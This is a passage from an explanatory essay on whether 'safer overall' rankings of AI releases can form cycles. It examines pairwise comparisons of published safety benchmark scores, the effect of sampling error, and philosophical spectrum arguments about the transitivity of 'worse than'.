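The bottom row is probably the most relevant to harm dimensions. Cycles also became more common as the number of models grew. With three measures, 98.3% of the rankings of three models were transitive, but only 80% of the rankings of nine models were. For random rankings, the figures were 94.4% and 14.2%.

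A cycle doesn't always prevent a choice, because it may involve only lower-ranked options. On OpenML, a collection of tests for simpler machine-learning methods, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a transitive ranking, but one method beat all the others in 61 of the 80. When no option beats all the others, the comparisons can still narrow the options to a shortlist.

The researchers also checked whether average ranks stay stable when a model is added. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models and added one more, which reversed the order of at least two of the original models in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude's speed rank fell by one place.

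These results cover models from 2023 and early 2024, and speed and length are not harms. Accuracy and efficiency are known to trade off, since larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Safety measures may agree more often if good training improves several of them at once, which would make cycles rarer than in the bottom row of the table. But the figures show that cycles can occur in ordinary test results, and that they depend heavily on the choice of measures.

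### Rankings that cannot form a cycle

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority comparisons never run in a circle when the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each dimension has one best point, and options get worse on that dimension as one moves away from it in either direction. Black showed that pairwise majority then gives a transitive ranking, provided that the number of dimensions is odd and there are no ties within a dimension.

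Imagine one model with a strict, medium or loose filter, and suppose the settings rank as follows:

| Harm dimension | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber requests | Strict | Medium | Loose |
| Unauthorised actions | Medium | Strict | Loose |
| Harmful advice | Loose | Medium | Strict |

The loose filter might be safest on harmful advice because the strict one also blocks good answers to people in a crisis. Each dimension has a different best setting, but the comparisons don't form a cycle. Medium beats strict on unauthorised actions and harmful advice, and it beats loose on cyber requests and unauthorised actions. Strict beats loose on cyber requests and unauthorised actions, so the overall order is medium, strict, loose.

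Medium wins because it is the middle of the three dimensions' best settings. Any stricter setting is worse on two of the three dimensions, the one that peaks at medium and the one that peaks at a looser setting. Any looser setting is likewise worse on two of the three. With more dimensions and settings, the middle peak still beats every other setting, and removing the winner and repeating the argument gives the rest of the ranking.

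With three options arranged on a line, single-peakedness means that the middle one is not the worst on any dimension. The original example fails this test in every arrangement, because A is worst on unauthorised actions, B on harmful advice and C on cyber requests.

This suggests that cycles are less likely when the options differ only in one setting, such as the strictness of a filter, than when they are different models with different strengths. A filter may still have unexpected effects, so this is worth checking. With only a few options, a developer can list every arrangement of them and look for one in which every dimension has a single peak.

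In the HELM MMLU data, 69.1% of cases were single-peaked, about twice the rate for random rankings. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 39.8% were single-peaked, although 80.84% of those rankings were transitive. Single-peakedness rules out a cycle, but many rankings without it have no cycle either. If the rankings are not single-peaked, the developer can work out the pairwise results to see whether they contain a cycle.

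### Cycles in published safety results

Checking safety results for a cycle requires at least three models that have taken the same three tests. Such results can be hard to find. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. But HELM Safety gives every model the same five tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) has results for six models from 2025, and three of them form a cycle on some of the tests.

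| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (blunt harmful requests) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (adversarial prompts) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| HarmBench (harmful behaviour) | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| XSTest (including needless refusals) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On the first three tests in the table, Llama beats R1, R1 beats Gemini, and Gemini beats Llama, each on two of the three tests. On all five tests, Gemini beats both others and Llama beats R1, so the cycle disappears. The full five-test ranking of the six models is GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, R1 and Grok 4. This is also the order of their average scores.

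There are 200 ways to choose three of the six models and three of the five tests. Only two give a cycle, both among Gemini, Llama and R1, whereas random rankings would give about 11 on average. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as one would expect if some developers do more safety work than others.

Newer models from a single company can form a cycle too. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* gives the share of difficult conversations in which each model avoided disallowed output:

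| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

GPT-5.3 Instant beats GPT-5.6 Sol on hate and gore, Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant on hate and nonviolent illicit behaviour, and GPT-5.5 Instant beats GPT-5.3 Instant on nonviolent illicit behaviour and gore. Again, the cycle depends on the choice of categories. When violent illicit behaviour, extremism, self-harm and sexual content also count, GPT-5.5 Instant beats both other models.

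EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), which describes its data as preliminary, contains another cycle. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale has sub-scores of 50, 78 and 67, GPT-5.3 Chat has 49, 99 and 65, and DeepSeek V4 Flash has 48, 96 and 68. Speciale beats GPT-5.3 Chat on two of the three sub-scores, by one point and two points, and loses the other by 21. GPT-5.3 Chat beats V4 Flash on two sub-scores, and V4 Flash beats Speciale on two. Speciale averages only 65, while the other two average about 71. The average gives a sensible answer here, and the cycle arises because pairwise majority ignores the size of the gaps, including the 21-point one.

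Many sets of results have no cycle. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with three earlier models on nine categories. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 tied with four categories each, both beat GPT-5.5, and all three beat GPT-5.1, so the newest model came third by pairwise majority. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.4, since most of the apparent declines were not statistically significant.

Coarse grades make ties more likely. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and uses grades such as "Good" and "Very Good". In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE all share the overall grade "Very Good". If grades for single hazards cluster similarly, many comparisons will be ties, and cycles will be rare because small differences won't show up in the grades.

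The cycles in real data are weaker evidence than they may seem. A search for cycles found them on three of several measures. Those measures are narrower than the harm dimensions in the invented example, since hate, gore and nonviolent illicit behaviour are all kinds of disallowed content. None of the cycles involves a comparison between misuse and unauthorised actions by agents, where safety goals may conflict more strongly. The OpenAI scores also come from difficult prompts, which OpenAI says are not representative of average traffic.

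### How sampling error creates and hides cycles

SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts (Stanford AIMS Lab, *SimpleSafetyTests*). Llama's lead over R1 on this test is about one prompt, as is R1's lead over Gemini. If R1 had matched Llama on it, the two would have tied overall with one win each, and there would have been no cycle. If Gemini had matched R1, those two would have tied overall too.

Such small gaps can easily be due to chance, but pairwise majority counts each one as a win, just as it counts a more reliable lead. If answers to different prompts are independent, a score of 0.98 on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.02. The gaps of 0.01 are half that. AnthropicRedTeam, by contrast, has 995 prompts, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* records, so Gemini's lead of 0.02 over Llama there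 is roughly four times its standard error.

Chance alone can produce a cycle among options that are equally safe. If three options had the same true rates on three dimensions, the test results would put them in a random order on each dimension. Leaving ties aside, about one set of tests in 18 would show a cycle.

Sampling error can also hide a real cycle. Suppose the rates in the invented example are the true ones, and the developer measures unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs of each option. The expected counts are one for B and two for C, but C will show fewer than B about 18% of the time. C would then beat both A and B and look like the clear winner. About another 21% of the time, B and C would show the same number and tie overall. Sampling error in this one comparison would therefore hide the cycle about 39% of the time, even if all the other measurements were perfect.

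Gordienko and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original questions. They started with 3,825 cases in which accuracy, time and length gave a transitive ranking. On average, a cycle appeared in 5.6% of the new samples, and the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of them.

New samples of the same questions don't capture every source of error. An earlier OpenAI test report gave GPT-5.3 Instant 0.904 on hate and GPT-5.5 Instant, before its updates, 0.827, while the August table gives both 1.000. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across reports because its policies, graders and datasets change. The differences on hate that help create the cycle in the August table are less than 0.02, so a change in the grader could affect the ranking more than a real difference in safety.

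A developer can reduce these problems by using more prompts and by counting only gaps that are clearly larger than the error. If it ignored gaps of 0.01 in the HELM Safety results, Gemini would beat both R1 and Llama across the three tests, and the cycle would disappear. But with this tolerance, Llama would tie with R1 on SimpleSafetyTests and R1 would tie with Gemini, yet Llama would still be ahead of Gemini.

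## Can many small differences in harm add up to a difference in kind?

Pairwise majority can rank options in a circle because it leaves out the size of the gaps. Some philosophers argue that this can happen even when people carefully weigh the size of each harm. Rachels (1998) relies on the idea that morally relevant differences in degree "can amount to differences in kind", and holds that pains of enormously different intensity are different in kind. A long series of small differences could then lead from one kind of harm to another, although no single difference seems to matter much.

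Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, introduces the problem with two questions he put to an audience of about forty people. He asked whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Everyone chose the shorter, more intense pain. He then asked them to compare two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture that leaves no memory and no lasting damage. The other has 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. All but one person preferred the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives lasted.

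These answers conflict. We can start with the life with two years of torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and several times as long. According to the first answer, each life is worse than the one before. Eventually the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. If "worse than" is transitive, this last life is worse than the one with torture, but according to the second answer it is much better.

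Temkin says he has asked thousands of people such questions and that well over 95% answered the same way. This is his informal estimate from audiences at talks, not a survey result. He also asked about the small trade-off in general terms, so we can't infer from their answers how people would judge each step of a particular chain.

### The premises

Temkin credits Rachels with the first spectrum argument against transitivity. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version in which each pain lasts 100 times as long as the one before. It starts with one year of agony and ends, 25 steps later, with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) uses a version in which each pain lasts only twice as long as the one before, so the mild pain lasts 2²⁵ (about 34 million) years.

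The argument also works with many people instead of one long life. Kraut's review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* compares ten people who are very seriously depressed six days a week with fifty who are slightly less depressed five days a week. If the second outcome is worse, a series of similar steps, each to a worse outcome, leads to an enormous number of people who feel "pretty down" once a month.

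Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out the premises precisely for pain and time. With people in place of years, they are:

- Small steps: a finite list of harms leads from a grave one to a trivial one, and each is only slightly milder than the one before.
- Trade-offs: however many people suffer one harm on the list, there is some larger number of people for whom the next harm would be worse overall.
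- A limit: no number of people suffering the trivial harm is worse than a certain number suffering the grave one.
- Transitivity: "worse than" is transitive.

Suppose that n₁ people suffer the grave harm, h₁. By the trade-off premise, there is a number n₂ such that n₂ people suffering h₂ is worse, then a number n₃ such that n₃ people suffering h₃ is worse than that, and so on to the trivial harm hₖ. By transitivity, nₖ people suffering hₖ is worse than n₁ people suffering h₁. This conclusion contradicts the limit if n₁ is the number mentioned there.

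At least one premise must therefore be false. Temkin once concluded that it was transitivity. He now finds each premise very hard to give up, and compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls and keeps changing his mind about which.

In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003) object that the chain may never reach the trivial harm. They compare it to Zeno's story of Achilles, who seems unable to catch the tortoise because the race divides into infinitely many shorter and shorter stages. If a grave harm has a severity of 100 and a trivial one a severity of 10, and each step halves the remaining gap, the severity falls to 55, 32.5, 21.25 and so on, but never reaches 10. Every step could then make things worse without the chain ending in a conflict.

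Carlson replies that this flaw is technical and easy to repair. If every step has the same size, the chain reaches the trivial harm after a finite number of steps. For example, going from 100 to 10 in steps of 1 takes 90 steps. He adds that people can probably tell apart only a finite number of levels of pain, so the steps can't keep shrinking forever. The small-steps premise above already includes this repair, because it requires a finite list.

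### How long the chain can be

A finite chain may still require more people than exist. Suppose that release 1 causes a grave harm to 1,000 people, and that each later release causes a slightly milder harm to five times as many people as the one before. Release 10 would harm about 1.95 billion people, and release 11 would harm about 9.8 billion, which is more than the world's population of about 8 billion. The chain therefore has at most nine steps, or 22 if the number of people only doubles each time.

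Nine steps are probably too few for all of them to be small. Pummer counts a difference in pain as slight only if it is barely perceptible and no greater than the difference between no pain and a hangnail, so reducing the pain of torture by nine such steps would still leave torture.

Early death makes the problem easier to calculate because the harm can be measured in years of life lost. In each row of this table, release 1 causes 1,000 people to die 40 years early.

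| People harmed at each step | Time lost per person at each step | Steps possible | Last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 10% less | 9 | 2.0 billion people die 15.5 years early |
| Twice as many | 10% less | 22 | 4.2 billion people die 3.9 years early |
| 5 times as many | 75% less | 9 | 2.0 billion people die 80 minutes early |
| 12% more | 10% less | 140 | 7.8 billion people die 8 minutes early |

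In the first two rows, the steps are fairly small, but the last release is a catastrophe, and almost anyone would agree that it is worse than release 1. This is not a paradox, because the harm never becomes trivial.

If each step cuts each person's loss by 75%, the chain does reach a very small harm, but the steps are large. The first step compares 1,000 people who die 40 years early with 5,000 who die 10 years early. Someone could reasonably deny that the second outcome is worse, and the difference in harm is not slight.

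The 140-step chain has small steps and ends in a trivial harm, but the number of people grows very slowly. Its first step compares 1,000 people who die 40 years early with 1,120 who die 36 years early. The total loss rises from 40,000 years to 40,320, but few people would find the second outcome clearly worse without calculating the totals. Someone who relies on these totals to judge each step has little reason to reject them at the end of the chain.

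So with 1,000 grave victims at the start, the world has too few people for a chain that combines slight steps, large increases in number and a trivial harm at the end. The premises seem compelling partly because they let the numbers grow without limit. Kraut makes a similar complaint about the case of depression, which he says works only because the imagination is "left free to run wild". He notes that if the step from ten people to fifty is not convincing, one can replace fifty with a thousand or two thousand. But a group of ten can grow a hundredfold only four times before another such increase would exceed the world's population.

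The chain can be longer because the same people can suffer a harm more than once. If everyone on Earth suffered a harm once a day for 80 years, there would be about 230 trillion harmful events. Starting from 1,000 events, that limit allows 16 fivefold steps instead of nine, or 37 doublings instead of 22. The gain is modest because each step multiplies the number of events needed. If severity fell by 10% at each step, after 37 steps the harm would still be about a fiftieth as bad as the first, which is not trivial if the first harm was death or torture.

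Repetition also affects whether the limit premise applies. One bad night's sleep is a small harm, but ten thousand bad nights can ruin someone's life. Temkin applies the premise only to mild harms that have little effect on a person's life, even over a long time. An extra mosquito bite each month seems to meet this condition, since it adds up to only 960 bites over 80 years. Many other small harms would not meet it if they kept happening to the same person.

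Given this arithmetic, a developer comparing real releases is unlikely to face the full conflict between the spectrum argument's premises, and can examine every step of any chain that does arise. The arithmetic doesn't refute the argument as a claim about the meaning of "worse", because if the premises are true for all possible numbers, they conflict whether or not those numbers can occur.

### Steps too small to feel

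Loosening A's safeguards by a tenth of a percentage point at a time, until it fulfils as many cyber requests as C, is closer to the case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) than to the spectrum argument it resembles. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back permanently. At each point he seems to have good reason to go up, yet at the highest settings he is in such pain that no sum of money would be worth it.

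Each of the self-torturer's steps seems to make things better, because he gets the money and feels no more pain than before, whereas in the spectrum argument people can perceive each difference in pain and each step seems to make things worse. White (2017) compares the self-torturer's puzzle to eating doughnuts. Today's doughnut brings pleasure and does negligible harm, but eating one every day may do a lot of harm. Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it.

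Loosening a safeguard resembles the self-torturer's choice because an ordinary test can't detect a single step. In a test of 1,000 requests, a rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, four times the 0.1-point change from one step. Yet if people send a million disallowed requests, each step lets the model fulfil another 1,000 of them. One more unit of current arguably does nothing to the self-torturer if he can't feel it, but the victims of those 1,000 requests may clearly feel the effects. The developer is wrong to treat the change as harmless, and can see this by adding up the expected number of fulfilled requests.

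### Letting trivial harms add up

One way to keep transitivity is to accept that enough trivial harms are worse than a grave one. Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, hold this view. Temkin tests it with a case he calls Lollipops for Life, in which giving a vast number of people one lick of a lollipop each requires an innocent person to suffer years of agony and a lonely death. If the number is large enough, a total utilitarian has to accept this trade, and Temkin thinks few others would.

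Pummer lists several philosophers who reply that intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. People struggle to picture a billion people as a thousand times more than a million, so a harm to a billion may feel hardly worse than the same harm to a million. That would explain why people deny that many trivial harms can outweigh a grave one, even if the trivial harms add up to more.

Adding up harms has less extreme results in the actual world. If 1,000 people die 40 years early, they lose 40,000 years in total, or about 2.6 minutes for each of the world's 8 billion people. Someone who simply adds up the time therefore agrees that the 1,000 deaths are worse than everyone on Earth dying two minutes early. But they must also say that everyone dying five minutes early would be worse than the 1,000 deaths, because that adds up to 76,000 years. Many people would reject this, even though they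 could in principle check the number.

Societies accept some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many people. A lower speed limit, for example, would save lives but add a few minutes to each journey. This gives some support to adding up small harms. However, most drivers both save the time and run the risk, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Someone could therefore accept the higher speed limit and still refuse to let the convenience of many users outweigh a grave harm to others.

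### Refusing one of the steps

Someone who wants to keep both transitivity and the limit can deny that every step makes things worse. Pummer describes two ways to do this. Either extra harm counts for less and less, and its total effect approaches a ceiling, or at some point a slight difference in severity outweighs any difference in quantity. Both views make the verdict extremely sensitive to small differences in severity. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it implausible.

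A simple formula shows the cost of a ceiling. Suppose that the badness of a harm to n people is

s × n / (n + 1,000,000)

where s is the severity of the harm to each person. However large n becomes, the result stays below s. A trivial harm can therefore never outweigh 1,000 deaths if its severity is less than about a thousandth of that of a death. But 10 million deaths would get a score of 0.909s and a billion deaths a score of 0.999s, so the other 990 million deaths would add only about a tenth. If severity is proportional to the years lost, the formula also ranks 10 million people dying 40 years early as worse than 50 million dying 36 years early. Few people would accept that.

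Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, gives a reason to doubt the judgments about single steps. When two options are very similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. In the spectrum argument, this would lead them to ignore the slight difference in pain and consider only its duration. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, the difference in pain is too large to ignore. This could explain why the judgments form a cycle, and it suggests that people repeat an error when they compare neighbouring pains. It doesn't show that any particular step is mistaken, since a small difference may really be less important than a large one.

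Pummer's main argument is that giving up transitivity would not solve the problem. We can compare each release directly with release 1 instead of with the one before it. Suppose that release 4 is worse than release 1, and that release 5 causes slightly milder harm than release 4 but to vastly more people. It would be odd if these extra people could make release 5 worse than release 4 but could not keep it worse than release 1. If they can keep it worse, the same reasoning applies to each later release, so the last release, with its trivial harm, is also worse than release 1.

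This argument uses only the principle that, if enough extra people can make up for a slight difference between two neighbours, they can also make up for it when we compare each neighbour with a third release. This principle is weaker than transitivity. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives only a weak reason to reject transitivity, because the other premises lead to trouble even without transitivity. A defender of the spectrum argument can reject the weaker principle too, by saying that different things matter in different comparisons. But this makes the position harder to defend, because the principle is about very similar cases.

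Nebel reaches a similar result by adding benefits. Suppose that every release in the chain also brings the same benefit, just large enough to make release 1 neither good nor bad overall. If each release is worse than the one before, some later one, say release 5, must be bad overall. Anything worse than something bad is itself bad, so release 6 and every later release are bad too. But release 1 is supposed to be worse than the last release, so it must also be bad, although the benefit was chosen to make it neutral. To avoid this contradiction, one would have to say that something worse than a bad release might not be bad, which is harder to believe than a failure of transitivity.

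### The paradox of the heap

A common reaction to the spectrum argument is that it is the same kind of trick as the paradox of the heap, or sorites. If one grain makes no difference to whether something is a heap, then a heap that loses its grains one at a time is still a heap when a single grain is left. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) gives an example with height. A thousand people stand in a row, each a millimetre shorter than the one before, from 2.5 metres down to about 1.5. The first person is tall, and a millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, yet the last person is not tall. The usual explanation is that "tall" is vague, so the premise about a millimetre seems true at every step but is not quite true throughout.

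Each step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to make things worse. Derek Parfit, a philosopher who studied related chains of populations, and Rachels both concluded that objections to the sorites are therefore irrelevant to spectrum arguments. Kraut also thinks that the resemblance alone proves nothing. We should reject the premise about single grains, but that gives us no reason to reject a premise about trade-offs between harms.

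Thomas answers that every spectrum argument contains a sorites. In terms of releases, call a level of severity "overtaking" if a harm at that level could be worse than release 1 if it struck enough people. The trade-off premise implies that the level just below release 1 is overtaking. If one level is overtaking, the next one down seems to be overtaking too, because it is only slightly milder. It follows that trivial harms are overtaking, which contradicts the limit premise. Each step down is supposed to make no difference to whether a level is overtaking, just as each millimetre is supposed to make no difference to whether someone is tall.

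Pummer doesn't think the original spectrum argument is a true sorites, but he agrees the version without transitivity is one. He compares it to an argument about baldness in which the hair gets thicker as it covers less of the head, until the head is bald except for one square inch with an extremely dense ponytail. At each step, more hair can make up for slightly narrower coverage, but the ponytail doesn't stop the rest of the head from being bald.

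If the boundary is vague, we still need to explain why every step seems to make things worse. One theory of vagueness considers all the acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, and calls a statement true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose there are 22 steps and 22 equally acceptable precise versions of "worse", and that on each version every step makes things worse except one, a different one each time. The claim that a given step makes things worse is then true on 21 of the 22 versions, or about 95%, so it is easy to mistake for a true statement. But the claim that all 22 steps make things worse is false on every version.

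With only nine steps, each claim would be true on eight of the nine versions, or about 89%. This fits the earlier result that the steps in a short chain have to be larger. With fewer steps, it should be easier to notice that some are doubtful.

### Worse, or only almost worse

Another reply is that some neighbouring releases are incomparable, as A and B may be. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) develops this idea, mainly for chains of populations. On this account, there may be several reasonable ways to weigh severity against numbers, and one release is worse than another only if it ranks as worse on all of them. If it ranks as worse on nearly all of them, it is only "almost worse", and the two are strictly incomparable.

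"Almost worse" is not transitive. Their simplest example shows this, applied here to four releases that cause milder and milder harm to more and more people. Each view draws a line somewhere on the scale of severity and ranks any harm above it as worse than any harm below it. Among harms on the same side, the one that affects more people is worse.

| View | Where it draws the line | Ranking, worst first |
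|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between releases 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 2 | Between releases 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 3 | Between releases 1 and 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Each release after the first is worse than the one before it on two of the three views, a different two each time, but release 1 is worse than release 4 on all three. Each view is transitive, so the pattern is a form of Condorcet's paradox with reasonable views in place of voters. Two-thirds is a low standard for "almost", but a longer chain can meet a higher one. With 22 steps, each release can be worse than the one before on 21 of 22 views, while the first is still worse than the last on all 22.

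At least two pairs of releases must be incomparable. If only releases 2 and 3 were incomparable, release 2 would be worse than release 1, release 1 worse than release 4, and release 4 worse than release 3. By transitivity, release 2 would then be worse than release 3, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable.

This reply explains why people feel fairly sure about each step and still reject the conclusion. But every view in the table has a line at which a slight difference in severity outweighs any number of people, so each has the fault Pummer calls hypersensitivity. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that such lines are unavoidable if each view gives a complete and transitive ranking. They reduce the problem by denying that any one line is correct, but Pummer thinks this is only slightly more plausible than a single correct line.

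The same table can represent the vagueness reply if each row is a precise version of "worse" instead of a reasonable view. One of two neighbouring releases may then be worse even though it is indeterminate which. Hájek and Rabinowicz instead hold that neither release is worse when reasonable views disagree. Thomas argues that the two replies can be combined, because it may also be vague which releases are incomparable.

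Suppose that everyone in an audience would refuse exactly one of 22 steps, with the refusals spread evenly over the chain. About 95% of them would then accept any given step, which is close to Temkin's informal estimate, and all of them could consistently reject the conclusion. High agreement on each step therefore doesn't show that anyone accepts every step. To find out, one would have to take the same people through a whole chain and record whether each person refuses any step.

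## Could "safer overall" itself be intransitive?

Suppose someone judges each harm in a spectrum to be worse than the one before it, but still thinks the first is worse than the last. Their judgments form a cycle. They may have misjudged at least one pair. Or every judgment may be correct, in which case "worse" is not transitive and "safer overall" may not be either.

### Cycles in a rule and cycles in a relation

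A comparison rule can produce cycles even if the relation it is meant to track is transitive. Pairwise majority produces a cycle among A, B and C, but it ignores the size of the gaps between them. A rule that took those sizes into account might not produce a cycle.

In *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face of axiological relativity*, Bosco (2020) describes someone who has to compare the volumes of assorted objects without knowing any formula. For two prisms with square bases and the same height, they compare the edges of the bases. They weigh objects made of the same material, and they put waterproof objects in jars of water to see which displaces more. Different pairs need different tests, but "has a greater volume than" is still transitive. If one of the objects were hollow, weighing could give the wrong answer, and the results might form a cycle. We would then attribute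 the cycle to the weighing rather than conclude that volume is intransitive.

However, we can't measure overall safety the way we can measure an object's volume by submerging it in a jar of water. We can trust that volume comparisons are transitive because each object has its own volume, whatever we compare it with. The dispute is partly about whether each release has its own amount of overall safety.

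### Two views of value

Temkin distinguishes two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on features of that outcome, so we could in principle represent it with a number, or a range if it is imprecise. "Better than" is then transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. Temkin thinks people reason this way about spectrums. When two pains are almost equally intense, people roughly multiply intensity by duration, so they judge the longer pain worse. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, they go by intensity instead. If each method is right for the pairs it is used on, "worse than" can form a cycle.

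The philosopher Oscar Horta suggested that the two principles behind these judgments contradict each other. Temkin denies this in *Reply to Horta*, arguing that each principle has a limited scope and that where one applies, the other doesn't. He compares this to love, which isn't transitive. John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim, and nobody finds this contradictory. In *Reply to Persson*, he points out that other respected principles also have a limited scope, including John Rawls's principles of justice.

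Using different factors to compare different pairs can produce a cycle, as a small change to the invented example shows. Suppose B and C swap their rates of unauthorised actions, so that A takes 3 per 1,000 runs, B takes 2 and C takes 1. Their cyber rates are still 2%, 4% and 6%. An evaluator judges the option with the lower cyber rate safer if the gap is at least three percentage points, and otherwise the one with the lower rate of unauthorised actions. B is then safer than A and C is safer than B, because the cyber gaps are only two points. But A is safer than C, because their cyber gap is four points.

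This rule adapts a relation of height and weight that Handfield invents in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*. Each verdict depends only on the two releases' figures, so a relation can be intransitive even if nothing outside the pair matters. Handfield also describes a relation that is transitive even though no object has a degree of it on its own. We could likewise call one release "clearly safer" than another if its cyber rate is at least two points lower. A release with a rate of 3% is then unranked against both A and B, so we can't give each release a number for how clearly safe it is. But if X is clearly safer than Y, and Y is clearly safer than Z, then X is clearly safer than Z. So showing that value is comparative isn't enough to show that it is intransitive.

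### What Temkin now claims

By 2014 Temkin considered his earlier claim that "better than" is intransitive "too strong, and hence misleading". He now describes his arguments as impossibility arguments, which show only that the premises can't all be true, and expects people to disagree for years about which one to give up.

Some philosophers, including John Broome and Temkin's critic Michael Huemer, think transitivity is not open to question because it is part of what "better" means. Huemer says that "x is better than y" just means that x has a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's degree of goodness depends on that thing alone. Temkin allows that people can use the word this way. But in the sense that matters to him, A is better than B if there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to that comparison. He argues that whether this relation is transitive depends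 on what our values are like, not on a definition. This seems right, but it isn't a reason to think the relation is intransitive.

One can accept Temkin's impossibility arguments and still keep transitivity. Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the premises conflict but mostly keeps transitivity, although one example involving infinity troubles him. It is also uncertain how many people hold all the other premises. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of Temkin's book, cites the only relevant study he knew of, in which a minority of respondents accepted both that harms should be added up in some cases and that they should not be in others, the two views that together produce the conflict.

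### Pairing the harms in two ways

Huemer argues that a cycle of harms would lead to a contradiction. Suppose there are six harms, each worse than the one before, but harm 1 is worse than harm 6. Would it be worse to suffer all the odd-numbered harms or all the even-numbered ones? We can pair the odd harms with the even ones in two ways.

| Pairs | Worse harm in each pair | Worse set |
|---|---|---|
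| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 | 2, 4, 6 | Even |
| 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 1 | 3, 5, 1 | Odd |

Each set comes out worse than the other. If we drop the claim that harm 1 is worse than harm 6, the second row no longer gives a uniform result and the contradiction disappears.

Temkin can't accept both verdicts, because in his reply to Horta he agrees that "better than" is asymmetric, so two things can't each be better than the other in the same context. To keep the cycle, he would have to reject the principle that one set of harms is worse than another if each harm in it is worse than its counterpart.

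This principle fails when the harms interact. In another case Huemer discusses, we face 1,000 choices affecting the same 1,010 people. In each one, a different person will suffer 1,000 days of pain unless we give everyone one day instead. Spreading the pain seems better each time, but if we always do it, all 1,010 people suffer 1,000 days, compared with only 1,000 people if we never do. One day of pain is much easier to bear than 1,000, so the effect of each choice depends on the others.

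Temkin gives a more extreme example of a conflict between principles of this kind. He imagines a world where new people arrive every day, spend one day in Hell and then live in Heaven forever. On the first day, the only person is in Hell, and so many people arrive after that that there are always twice as many in Hell as in Heaven. In a second world, Heaven and Hell are swapped, so each person spends one day in Heaven and then lives in Hell forever. The second world is better on every day, but the first is better for every person. Temkin prefers the first, so he rejects the principle that a world is better if it is better at every moment.

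The example depends on the worlds lasting forever, though. If they ended after four days, 18 of the 27 people in the first world would have experienced only Hell, and that world would no longer be better for everyone. Huemer's argument needs only six harms, and we can suppose that they fall on separate groups of people who never affect each other. It is then hard to see why the pairing principle should fail. Someone who still rejects it would have to say that a company could replace each of three unrelated products with a more harmful one and not do more harm overall.

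### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a developer believes that A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A, and will pay $10,000 each time it switches to a safer release. If it starts with A, it will pay to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, spending $30,000 to end up with the release it started with.

Handfield makes this argument in another paper, *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. If "better" were intransitive, reason could require someone to make such a series of trades. But making them is clearly irrational, so "better" must be transitive. Temkin denies that reason would require the trades. The argument assumes that a rational person always takes the best option available at the moment, but someone who followed this rule would never accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain,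 such as by giving up smoking or studying for an exam.

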